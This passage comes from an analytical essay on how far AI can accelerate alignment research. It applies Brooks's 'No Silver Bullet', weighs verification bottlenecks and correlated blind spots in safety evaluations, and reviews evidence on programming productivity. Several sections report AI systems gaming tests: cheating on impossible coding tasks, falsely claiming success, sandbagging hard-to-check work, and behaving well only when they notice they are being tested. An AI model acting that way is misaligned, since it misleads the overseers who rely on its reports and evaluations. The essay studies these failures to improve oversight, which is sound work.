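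The claim that deciding is the hard part has some support. Brooks's remark about verification applies almost unchanged, because a method that gets a perfect score on a test of honesty has met the test's specification, but someone still has to decide whether the test measures honesty. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. But a task can be hard without taking long, and the bound depends only on time. Leike's case for a large speedup relies on that difference.

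Brooks's reasons for thinking that the essence cannot be simplified also fit research less well than they fit software. He contrasted programming with physics, where researchers made great progress for three centuries by building simple models of complicated phenomena. He thought this would not work in software because the complicated details are essential to it. Brooks reprinted an objection from one of his correspondents, Steve Lukasik: "Yesterday's complexity is tomorrow's order." He answered that somebody has to specify each of a program's countless details exactly. Nobody specifies the details of a trained neural network that way. Alignment researchers study a system that training has already produced, as physicists study nature, and they might find a principle that removes much of the difficulty. Brooks's argument gives no reason to expect such a principle, but it does not rule one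 out.

The argument's weakest claim is that deciding will stay slow. Better tools don't remove essential complexity, but the time it takes to deal with depends on who is doing the work. In 1986 only people could do conceptual work, so Brooks could assume that if tools couldn't remove a difficulty, they couldn't reduce the time spent on it either. If an AI system does a week's worth of sound thinking in an hour, it saves the researcher nearly a week, even though the problem is as complex as before. Great designers, whom Brooks considered scarce, would also be much less scarce if they were AI systems, because a company could copy them.

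AI may speed up decisions about what to study even if people continue to make them. Brooks recommended prototypes because people often find out what they want by trying things, and a quick experiment can similarly help a researcher who is unsure of her question. Better judgement can also make up for slow experiments. In the online debate *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor argued that the slowest step can hold back a complex process but conceded that an AI with superhuman skill at choosing experiments could partly compensate. In Brooks's equation, such an AI would lower the frequency of experiments rather than the time each one takes.

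### Who has made this argument

Some writers have explicitly applied Brooks's argument to AI coding tools. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that AI can automate implementation but cannot remove the essential complexity, which lies in the problem's constraints, requirements and changing goals. It adds that programmers may lose some of the gain because they have to understand, check and maintain AI-written code. McKinney reaches much the same conclusion from his own work. He thinks agents struggle with design problems that have no precedent, though he acknowledges that his complaints may look quaint in two years.

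Apparently nobody has applied Brooks's essay by name to alignment research. The closest published argument is David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). In March 2026 he expected AI to automate well-specified technical work almost completely within 6 to 12 months. He thought the main bottleneck was strategic judgement and what he calls formalisation, turning a vague concern into a precise question that researchers can work on. For example, a deceptively aligned model only pretends to share its developers' goals. To formalise that concern, researchers would have to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing.

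Africa reports that three of the five research agendas he considered still lacked the right precise questions. He admits that there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI does formalisation. He estimates that AI might make people about twice as fast at this, with no larger change within 18 months. He treats this as a modest improvement, but it would double the ceiling. If half of a project is formalisation and the other half becomes instantaneous, the whole project can go at most 2 times faster without AI help on formalisation, and 4 times faster if AI doubles the speed of formalisation. The 18 months end in September 2027, and Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated AI is a reason not to rely on that timeline.

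*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also predicts that more capable AI will speed up alignment research less than AI developers hope, but for a different reason. It argues that progress depends mainly on building up institutions rather than on more capable AI. Slow institutions are not essential complexity in Brooks's sense, because they aren't part of the problem of aligning a model. They would still lower the ceiling, because the formula includes everything that AI doesn't speed up.

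Africa also says that a better way to check claims about alignment would change his mind. For example, a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a proposed definition would let researchers find out sooner whether the definition captures what they care about. AI could then do some of the work he now reserves for human judgement.

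## The case that checking the work sets the pace

Some researchers think checking the work is the main limit on speed, because the field advances only when people can tell which results are right. Unlike Brooks's ceiling, this limit would remain even if AI did all the conceptual work. A sound argument that a model is safe is of little use to a company that cannot tell it from a convincing but mistaken one.

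Bowkis and colleagues make this case in detail. Their main concern is that automated research could lead a company to believe a dangerous system is safe. The same problem also affects speed, because a company that worries about hidden errors has to spend longer checking the results or put less trust in them.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues follow Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp ones, which have a clear test of success, to fuzzy ones, on which experts may disagree. Writing a program that trains a model on a given set of examples is crisp, while deciding what a paper about deception in one model implies for other models is fuzzy.

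Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could write down rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether someone else has done it correctly. Similarly, a researcher can often see that a chatbot's reply flatters the user.

Human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise tasks, and people tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more reviewers doesn't help much. Suppose a researcher trains a small model to deceive and finds a method that detects the deception. She then has to judge whether the method would work on a far more capable model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it. Neither she nor her reviewers have ever seen such a model.

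Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that research contains many such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, with little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to read an ambiguous transcript. A reviewer who checks only that the program runs correctly will miss mistakes in these decisions.

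### The overall safety assessment

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, all the research feeds into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal report, a collection of experimental results or one person's judgement. Developers need the estimate to be calibrated, meaning that among systems with an estimated risk of 1%, about 1% really are scheming. They also need the estimated risk to be low. If it is, they release the system, which then helps to assess its successor, so an error in one assessment can affect all later ones.

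Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with mistakes that nobody notices. They assume that the agents doing the research are honest and do not deliberately sabotage it. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, because people would then at least know they had failed.

People or agents can make mistakes when they infer what they care about from what they can measure. An early assessment might rest on many experiments in which the model behaved well, along with some evidence from inside the network. Somebody has to judge whether the experiments covered enough kinds of situation and whether the good behaviour would continue outside them.

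Even if every experiment is sound, people can combine the results incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. Ten independent pieces of evidence would be reassuring, but these papers might all assume the persona selection model, a theory of why language models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong together, and the risk is much higher than it seemed.

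### What a shared blind spot does

Suppose a developer has three evaluations that each miss a misaligned model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that all three evaluations work only if the model doesn't notice it is being tested, and that 5% of misaligned models notice and behave well throughout. Those models pass all three, so the evaluations together miss at least one misaligned model in twenty, which is fifty times as often as the developer believes.

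The table shows what happens as the developer adds evaluations. Each evaluation still misses one misaligned model in ten, and the misses are independent outside the blind spot.

| Number of evaluations | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

If the developer initially put the chance that the model was misaligned at 1 in 5, and aligned models always pass, three passes would seem to reduce that chance to about 1 in 4,000. With the blind spot, the chance is about 1 in 80.

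After the second evaluation, running more of the same kind adds almost nothing. A thousand agents could run a thousand of them in an afternoon without making the developer any safer. The developer needs an evaluation with a different weakness, and to design one, somebody first has to notice the weakness the others share.

Some shared weaknesses are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique, but others aren't, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed models couldn't do this fail together. One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely the loans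 were to fail together, so their models all went wrong when prices fell.

### Why errors in AI-made research may be harder to spot

Human research has shared blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble from AI.

The argument relies most on how developers train the agents. If people reward work that looks right to them, training removes the kinds of mistake they notice and leaves the kinds they don't. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but nobody has optimised them for it to the same extent.

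Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. The problem takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer may never think to look for it.

Another reason is that agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same errors. Agents also produce so much research that an assessment may rest on far more studies than people are used to combining. Those studies may have more hidden connections among them, and reviewers are under pressure to hurry.

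Finally, a solution for very capable systems may depend on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case giving reviewers more time would not help.

Current models provide some evidence for the first of these reasons. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, and suggests that flawed grading in training is the main cause of such problems. But people caught these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The claim that they will become harder to catch is a prediction.

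The errors may also compound. Once agents design the metrics they optimize, a flaw in one metric will affect every study that relies on it.

### Why trial and error may not correct them

Science can usually survive poor judgement because later experiments expose it. The aether theory lasted a long time, but experiments helped to end it. This correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the most direct experiment is to release a powerful system and see whether it does something terrible.

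Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares this with testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients is the most informative test, but if it fails, a patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects in people. Capabilities researchers have an easier choice, because good ideas eventually raise benchmark scores or profits, and an idea that fails mostly costs money. Griffin claims only that this feedback is fairly safe, because a more capable system may still be dangerous.

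If capabilities research has plenty of safe feedback and alignment research has little, capabilities research could accelerate while alignment research is held up by the need for human judgement. Griffin concludes that automated alignment could fail for this reason even if alignment is solvable in principle.

Trial and error works for many problems with today's models. Developers can release a model that flatters its users, notice the complaints and train a better one. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people can test their methods on weak models, where mistakes do little harm. They doubt that the methods will carry over to systems so capable that one mistake could be irreversible.

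### How review limits speed

Suppose a team has two reviewers who can each spend ten hours a week checking results, and each result takes five hours to check. Together they can check four results a week, which is enough if the team produces four. If agents raise production tenfold, to forty a week, the reviewers still check only four, and the other thirty-six join a queue. After ten weeks the queue contains 360 results, which would take the reviewers ninety weeks to check.

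The reviewers would do better to pick the four most promising of the forty results. That should raise the value of what they check, but it also makes them more likely to pick results that look better than they are.

The team could also move everyone from doing research to checking it. Leike had claimed that checking research is easier than producing it, and in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* he extended that claim to alignment. If checking takes a tenth as long as producing, the team could check ten times as much research as it used to produce. That would be a large speedup, but better agents would not raise it past tenfold unless they also made checking faster.

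*Could we automate AI alignment research* applies Amdahl's law to the question of how much of the work AI would have to take over to do a thousand years of research in a week, as Leike once imagined. That pace would leave little time for review. If the roughly 600 people in the field in 2025 checked all of that research, each would have to review one researcher's weekly output every 28 minutes.

However, people can accept work without checking it and give it less weight. Another reader of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues thought this was more likely than false confidence. People would know that some of the research was bad but not which parts, so they would trust all of it less, much as they already ask for stronger evidence that AI-written code is correct. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones.

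In this illustration, a thousandfold increase in output brings a much smaller increase in knowledge. The speedup could still be large, since thousands of good papers would be a lot for a field with hundreds of researchers. Its size depends on whether the errors in the papers are independent. If they are, many weak results can add up to strong evidence, but if they come from a shared blind spot, the evidence stops improving, as in the table.

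Better tools might shorten the review. A reader trying to build one described an interface that states each study's hypothesis, lets a reviewer repeat the work with one click and shows which studies use the same data. None of the versions had yet proved more useful than the reader's ordinary way of working with agents. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people have less to check. They would test these studies by checking whether another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would show whether the new studies were faithful to the original research, but both could still be wrong.

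Scalable oversight methods split a hard judgement into simpler ones to make checking easier. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. But many of the parts will still be fuzzy, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

### Where alignment resembles other sciences

Carlsmith is more optimistic about checking because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science. Biologists and physicists also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. When they disagree, they run more experiments and often end up agreeing. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can repeat experiments quickly and inspect or change any part of a model. Carlsmith also expects companies to put a great deal of effort into evaluating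 AI research, because automating other sciences will require it.

This reply holds for claims that people can test on models they already have. If an agent reports that a training method reduces sycophancy, another group can try the method on a different model and measure the result. Agents could do most of that checking too.

It holds less well for conceptual research, which people have to judge by argument, as they do in philosophy. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging work this way. He also accepts that a safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

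A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so somebody had to suspect that one experiment was measuring something else. Carlsmith answered that once somebody proposes such an explanation, an experiment can probably test it. The commenter replied that people can usually check a flaw that an AI system points out in a paper, but if it finds none, they can't confirm that it hasn't missed any.

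Experiments could at least measure how often reviewers miss errors. Carlsmith suggests planting deliberate errors in philosophical arguments to see whether a method of review catches them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses agents to find them. The results would show how much time reviewers can safely save when checking for errors like the planted ones, but would be less informative about errors that nobody has thought of.

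### Checking the researcher instead of the research

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. To judge whether a physics textbook is reliable, a reader can work through the physics or look into who wrote the book and how other physicists reviewed it, and most people do some of both. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent it, but should be less convinced by the same alibi from a superintelligence.

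With AI, judging the process means finding out how a system will behave on tasks that people can't mark. Researchers might train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to predict its performance on problems too hard for people to mark. They might also look inside the network for signs that it is trying to do the task properly.

This could speed up research a great deal. If people had good reason to trust an agent, they would not need five hours to check each of its results. They could check the agent thoroughly once and rely on that check for everything it did, which would remove most of the queue.

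People can't confirm that an agent's good performance carries over to tasks they can't reliably mark. An agent that has learned to do good research and one that has learned to do research that looks good to people may get the same marks on every problem people can judge, and differ only on the problems people can't judge. People also have to repeat the check for each new generation of agents. If the check misses a flaw, the flaw may affect all of an agent's results, whereas a mistake in reviewing one paper affects only that paper and the work that relies on it.

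### Reviewing only the important results

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, raised the problem of correlated errors with Leike in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. Pfau argued that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection. He added that fuzzy judgements occur throughout a project, even in what an agent chooses to plot, so people can't find and double-check them all.

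Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected a period in which AI did more and more of the research while people still evaluated the important results. When they found an error the agents kept making, they could change the agents' instructions to avoid it. He also thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much.

This is a reasonable description of how a laboratory could work while its researchers still understand what the agents produce. If one result in a hundred is important, people can review all the important ones with a hundredth of the effort of reviewing everything. They can also correct a mistake in every copy of an agent at once by changing the instructions, which no one can do with human researchers.

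However, it works only for errors that people notice. Repeating the most interesting experiments, as Leike also suggested, exposes results that arose by chance. But if all copies of an agent make the same false assumption, they will confirm the same wrong answer.

Somebody also has to decide which results are important. If agents decide, people depend on the agents' judgement about what to check. If people decide, they need time to learn enough about the rest of the research to choose well. In the ten-paper example, a reviewer could pick the most important paper, find nothing wrong with its experiments and still miss the theory that all ten depend on.

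## What programming tools achieved before and after Brooks's prediction

If Brooks was right that accidental work took up half of a programmer's effort or less, later tools for that work could at most double productivity. Programmers have adopted many tools in the 40 years since his prediction, and how much those tools raised productivity is a test of that limit.

### The gains Brooks counted

Brooks thought high-level languages had helped programmers more than any other advance before 1986. These languages let a programmer write a line such as "total = price + tax", which the computer translates into machine instructions. Programmers had previously dealt with bits, registers and channels themselves. Brooks wrote that most observers credited the change with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, though he cited no measurement.

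Brooks ranked time-sharing lower. It let many people use one computer at once, each at a terminal. Previously, programmers handed in a job and forgot the details of their work while they waited for the result. He thought time-sharing helped mainly by preventing this. He also credited Unix and Interlisp, two programming environments whose tools shared file formats and could pass results to one another, with improving productivity by "integral factors", meaning at least twofold.

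If the gains multiply, fivefold and twofold alone make tenfold, so programming tools had already brought an order-of-magnitude improvement, in several steps, before Brooks made his prediction. He expected later steps to be smaller, arguing that moving away from machine code had brought the biggest payoff from languages, that nobody notices a computer's response time once it falls below about a tenth of a second, and that further returns from programming environments "must be marginal".

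Of these tools, only time-sharing was tested in an early controlled experiment. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, had 12 experienced programmers each write two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program online, using time-sharing, and the other offline, with a two-hour wait for the result of each run. The algebra program took an average of 34.5 hours to debug online and 50.2 offline, and the maze program took 4.0 hours online and 12.3 offline. The task speedups for debugging alone were therefore about 1.5 and 3.1.

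Those hours include the waiting, and the 8.3-hour gap on the maze program is about what four waits would add. In a 1968 journal article on the work, Sackman and colleagues suggested that the advantage of working interactively might disappear as the waits became shorter. But they had also tested nine trainees, whose waits usually lasted minutes, and working interactively saved the trainees considerably more time than the waits could explain, which fits Brooks's point about forgetting.

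However, the evidence is weak. Among the experienced programmers, the difference between online and offline work was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for coding skill. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson criticized an earlier paper on the experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant.

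Differences between the programmers were much larger than the effect of the tool. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Half of the programmers were working online and half offline, so the tool may explain some of that ratio, but not much of it. Shape of Code's blog post *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019) reports that in programming experiments, differences between people usually have the largest effect, followed by practice, and then by the tool or technique. The post reports only one possible exception. An experiment with a dozen people can therefore easily fail to detect a tool that makes everyone twice as fast.

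### The ten years after 1986

The best evidence on the decade Brooks's prediction covered is a handful of expert opinions that Brooks collected in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*. Capers Jones, who studied software productivity, estimated that structured programming methods gave a threefold gain over ten years. The consultant Ed Yourdon reported seeing fivefold improvements from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco, another consultant, had not seen any organisation improve tenfold, even with all the new techniques combined.

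Brooks had held out more hope for object-oriented programming, which builds programs from self-contained units that other programs can reuse, than for any other technique, but it spread slowly. He thought this was because a company had to retrain its programmers at once but got most of the benefit years later, when it extended the software or built a successor. As late as 2002, the organisers of a workshop on software engineering wrote that there was no evidence that the new methods had raised productivity. The computer scientist Daniel Berry, who quoted them, held a view close to Brooks's. He argued that every method has a painful step that programmers put off, usually the one where they have to deal with changing requirements.

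In *Biting the silver bullet*, Harel (1992), an early critic, agreed with most of Brooks's specific points but stressed developments too recent for Brooks to have weighed. By Brooks's account, Harel objected that Brooks drew too sharp a line between essence and accident, judged each tool in isolation, and looked only ten years ahead. Brooks replied that the line was the whole point of his essay, and that he judged tools individually because their promoters made extravagant claims for each one. He defended the ten-year limit by asking who in 1975 had predicted the microcomputers of the 1980s.

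Harel's complaint about judging tools in isolation matters for estimating how fast work can go, rather than for evaluating a single product. Four tools that each make the whole job 1.8 times faster make it more than ten times faster together, though none is a silver bullet by itself. Brooks had allowed for such combined gains in 1986.

Harel placed his own hopes in visual models of a system, which he expected to improve how engineers think as well as how they record their designs. Brooks accepted that modelling addresses the essential difficulties of building software. In *From Play-In Scenarios to Code* (2001), Harel wrote that research since 1992 had only supported his optimism. He proposed a way to turn requirements that users could demonstrate on screen into a working program, which he still called "an achievable dream".

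The software entrepreneur Brad Cox (1990), in *There Is a Silver Bullet*, argued that the answer was "a cultural change rather than a technological change". Programmers built nearly everything from scratch, as colonial gunsmiths had made every part of a gun to fit. Cox wanted a market in standard software parts, from which people could assemble solutions to their own problems. His company had been selling such parts for years, and he acknowledged that they were hard to make reusable, document and keep working on new machines, and that programmers preferred to write their own.

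Brooks agreed "enthusiastically" with Cox that reusable parts address the essential difficulty of software, but the market for them developed slowly. In 1994, *Software's Chronic Crisis*, in Scientific American, still described the vast majority of code as handcrafted. In 1995 Yourdon estimated that a reusable part took twice the effort of a single-use one, and Brooks thought it took three times. At three times the effort, a reusable part breaks even on its third use if each use saves the full effort of writing a new part.

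### A measured gain from scripting languages

Cheap, ready-made software components did eventually arrive, partly through scripting languages such as Perl and Python, which include tools for common jobs like searching text and manage memory automatically. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000) compared four scripting languages with C, C++ and Java, using 80 programs that all turned telephone numbers into strings of words from a dictionary of 73,113 words.

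The median time to design, write and test the program was 3.1 hours in the scripting languages and 10.0 hours in the others. Prechelt treated this threefold difference with caution because he had not randomly assigned programmers to languages. Computer science students wrote the C, C++ and Java programs in a supervised experiment, while volunteers on the internet wrote the scripts and reported their own hours. His fuller report, *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (2000), quotes a volunteer who did not count the two weeks between reading the task and starting work, "during which my subconscious may have already worked on the solution". The volunteers also had the correct answers for a large set of test inputs.

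Prechelt checked the reported hours against an old rule of thumb that programmers write about the same number of lines per hour in any language. The volunteers' figures mostly fitted the rule, and the other programs typically had two or three times as many lines as theirs. He estimated the advantage at about a factor of two. Programmers using the same language generally differed from one another more than the languages did.

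A twofold speedup is hard to reconcile with Brooks's estimate. If changing the language halves the total time, at least half of the time in the older language went to accidental work. C was already in use in 1986, so by his estimate this one change would have achieved all the speedup that tools for accidental work could ever provide.

But Prechelt gave the programmers a finished specification, so the part that Brooks considered hardest was already done. (About a third of the programmers still misread one sentence of it, and few of those could find the mistake without help.) On a large project that starts without a specification, the same languages would save a smaller share of the time.

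Brooks might also have classified the gain differently. Luu points out that Brooks treated a new language as a tool for accidental work, but buying ready-made software as a way to reduce essential work. A text-searching tool saves the programmer the same thinking whether it comes with the language or from a separate library. If ready-made parts count as reducing essential work, Prechelt's result is compatible with Brooks's estimate, but then the ceiling doesn't apply to a large class of tools.

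### Luu's critique

Luu mainly objects to how Brooks arrived at his estimate. Brooks looked at the problems programmers worked on and the tools he could imagine, and judged from those how much of programming was accidental. His estimate left out problems that involved so much tedious work that no reasonable person would start on them.

Suppose a programmer in 1986 spends 20 hours a week thinking and 20 hours on tedious work. She concludes that half her work is accidental. She also wants to answer a question that would take 10 hours of thought and 2,000 hours of tedious work, but she never tries because it would take too long. That project is more than 99% accidental, but a survey of her working week would not count it. If new tools make the tedious work a hundred times faster, the project takes 30 hours and she does it.

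In one of Luu's examples from his own job, he had to collect log files from many machines and sort their contents into categories. He thinks the program to fetch the files would have taken more than ten times as long to write in 1986, because modern scripting languages didn't exist yet. Reading and classifying the logs took him a few minutes with a free library, and would probably have taken more than an hour without one. Even after these gains, he considers the task almost entirely accidental, because he wouldn't have needed to write any code if the logs had all had the same format.

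Another of Luu's tasks, querying data about how efficiently his company's software ran, would not have been feasible in 1986. Each query used about a year of a single processor's time and finished in minutes. Luu roughly estimates that one such query would have tied up ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and the manufacturer reportedly made only 27. Brooks had written that even if computers became ten times faster, programmers would still spend most of their day thinking. Luu replies that slow computers had limited which problems Brooks could think of.

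His largest example is Windows 2000, which Microsoft developed in the 1990s. Big programming projects use version control, software that records every change and combines the work of different people. Microsoft had no system that could handle 30 million lines of code and also support branches, separate copies in which a group can work before merging its changes back, so teams copied the entire code and merged it by hand. About 5,000 people worked on Windows 2000, including 1,400 developers. They could merge 100 changes on a good day, or one per developer every 14 working days, and none when the combined program failed to build.

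Developers who wrote code faster would only have had more changes waiting to be merged. Luu thinks better version control, better testing and faster machines could have made the project at least ten times faster. Brooks had suggested in 1986 that the biggest remaining gain from programming environments might come from something similar to version control, databases that kept a team's details up to date, but he did not expect the gain to be large.

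Luu makes a similar case for continuous integration, in which a team merges its changes many times a day and a computer automatically builds and tests the result. In 1995 Brooks had heard that Microsoft built its software every night, and he wondered whether even that was too much work. Luu estimates that for a large project, continuous integration and a program that always builds should at least double productivity compared with building once a week. He calls the speedup "infinite" for some modern systems, such as a database spread reliably over many machines, because he thinks that most teams using the testing practices of the 1980s would never finish them.

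### How much of Brooks's ceiling survives

None of this refutes the prediction that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. Luu's tenfold figure for Windows 2000 combines several improvements, and Prechelt's figure for programming languages is only twofold. Luu objects that it hardly matters whether the gain comes from one improvement or two, because "if it's two improvements, we'll use them both." Luu also considers the prediction too vague to test, since nobody can say what counts as a single development.

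Brooks's estimate that half or less of the work was accidental is harder to defend. If it is right, eliminating all the accidental work could at most double productivity, and programmers have since gained better languages, free libraries, version control, automated testing and far faster machines. Brooks wrote in 1995 that a tenfold gain over 40 years, which is less than a doubling per decade, would be "hardly magical". But that gain is five times what eliminating accidental work could deliver under his estimate, so most of it would have to come from reducing the essential work.

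Still, apart from Prechelt's, these gains are mostly guesses. Luu imagined how long he would have taken with the tools of 1986, rather than timing anyone using them. Many of his figures also apply to only one step of a task, so they can't simply be multiplied together. He says his favourite plotting library makes plotting at least twice as fast, but if plotting takes a tenth of a job, doubling its speed makes the whole job only about 5% faster.

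His examples also come from work where the question is easy to state and the labour is in getting the answer. He estimates that the essential share of his metrics task is at most 1%. McKinney, who builds data tools with coding agents, finds that the remaining hard part is design. Both may be right about their own work, in which case no single essential share applies to all programming, let alone to research.

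Gains are hardest to measure on work that used to be impossible. In the illustration above, the neglected project went from 2,010 hours to 30, a task speedup of 67. As in METR's analysis of value uplift, that figure overstates the gain, because the answer was never worth 2,010 hours to her. An "infinite" speedup on a database that nobody could have built overstates the gain in the same way.

### From programming tools to research

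Anyone who calculates a ceiling on alignment research speedups from how researchers spend their time today will repeat the mistake that Luu found in Brooks. Researchers choose projects that are feasible for them. Few would repeat every published experiment on 20 other models, or read a million transcripts, so the tedious work in such projects takes up little of their time.

The comparison with software also has a limit. Programmers gain whenever they become able to build something new and useful. Alignment researchers can gain in this way too, but they also have to determine whether a given system is safe enough to release, and a new kind of experiment speeds that up only if its results bear on the question.

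Tools have sometimes removed work that looked like hard thinking. Luu mentions that writing a spellchecker was a serious engineering problem in the mid-1980s, because computers were so slow. Much of the ingenuity went into working around that slowness, and faster machines made it unnecessary. Some research taste may likewise become unnecessary if researchers can try many ideas instead of choosing between them, as Leike suggested. That would require cheap computing time as well as code that is quick to write.

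## Which parts of alignment research are essential complexity

The essential complexity of alignment research consists of the conceptual difficulties that would remain if a machine could instantly write any program and run any possible experiment for free. The researcher would still have to describe exactly what she wanted.

### What free code and experiments would leave

A researcher might suspect that training a model on examples in which it admits its own mistakes will make it deceive users less. With automation, her choice of question would matter less, because she could try dozens of ideas instead of one. Wen and colleagues consider it debatable whether automated researchers need taste or just a diverse set of ideas. But they were working on a problem with a score, which they could use to identify the best ideas. Without a score, somebody has to compare the results and judge which ones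 matter for the safety of real models. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a whole body of research in this way among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

The machine would not help define deception. The researcher would have to decide whether a model deceives when it leaves out an important fact, or when it repeats a falsehood it learned in training. Each answer leads to a different measurement. Africa gives a harder case, the "persona", or character, that a model seems to adopt. Researchers could define it as a pattern that the model's behaviour keeps returning to, a hidden variable behind many of its answers, or a cluster in its internal activity. They could run the experiments for all three definitions and still not know which one captures what worries them.

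She also needs a test that could prove her wrong. If the model deceives less after training, the cause may be the admissions of error or the extra training on careful, polite text. To tell these apart, she could train a second model on equally careful, polite examples that contain no admissions. The machine would run that comparison as soon as she asked, but she would have to think of it first. The machine would still help with the design, since she could try a rough version, see an odd result and improve it.

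Writing code and restarting crashed jobs are accidental work almost by definition. Debugging is a mix of accidental and essential work. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, quotes a researcher who finds code much harder to debug when it runs without an error but gives wrong results. To suspect such a bug, a person has to know roughly what the right result would look like.

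She would still have to read transcripts, and there would be far more of them. A lot of this is counting, which an assistant or a program can do once she has defined an evasive answer and marked some examples. But researchers also read transcripts to notice things they didn't expect, such as a model that keeps saying it may be in a test, and they can't write full instructions for that in advance.

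Unlimited experiments would settle some disputes about what the results show. If a researcher suspected that her method had only taught a model to dodge questions, she could measure how often it declined to answer. Other questions would stay open, because she still couldn't test the method on a model more capable than any that exists, or safely give a powerful model a real chance to do harm.

### Coding that contains judgement

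An evaluation is mostly routine code that sends prompts to a model and stores the replies, but it also contains many small decisions about what counts as misbehaviour. Suppose a researcher is testing whether coding agents cheat, and an agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. That looks like cheating, unless the test was wrong. If the agent deletes a correct test but tells the user, the researcher has to decide whether that counts as cheating. Each decision may take one line of code, but it commits her to a view of how an agent ought to behave.

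Wen and colleagues made decisions like these when they built the datasets for their automated researchers. For the coding problems, they made correct and incorrect solutions equally common at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't score well by looking at difficulty alone. This change is easy to program, but it was hard to think of the ways a model might score well without doing the task.

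A fault in a tool can also look like a finding. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, An (2026) had AI models write mathematics questions in the style of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and had two other copies of those models grade them alongside real SAT questions. One grader, Gemini, gave the real questions 4.18 out of 5 for avoiding unsupported claims, against about 4.9 for the AI-written ones. The other grader gave the same real questions full marks. An's explanation for the low score is that some of the real questions referred to graphs that were lost when software extracted the text from PDF files. The cause was accidental, but somebody had to find the score suspicious and trace its cause.

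Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, splitting a task wherever AI might take over one part much earlier than another. The divisions were meant to be finest where a task seemed to need taste. A researcher can divide her work on an evaluation this way on paper, but she often makes the decisions while writing the code. If she records all of that time as coding, she will overstate the accidental share of her work. If she hands the coding to an agent, she also hands over many of the decisions.

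### Waiting

Waiting also slows research, and it is separate from both conceptual work and struggling with clumsy tools. A researcher might wait two days for a model to train. The imaginary machine would spare her that wait, but a coding assistant doesn't, and it doesn't shorten the wait for a colleague's comments either.

Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who can now get a first answer to a research question with almost no human effort. He used to put something together himself or ask a student to run a short test, but now it takes "just me, Claude Code, and a few days of GPU time".

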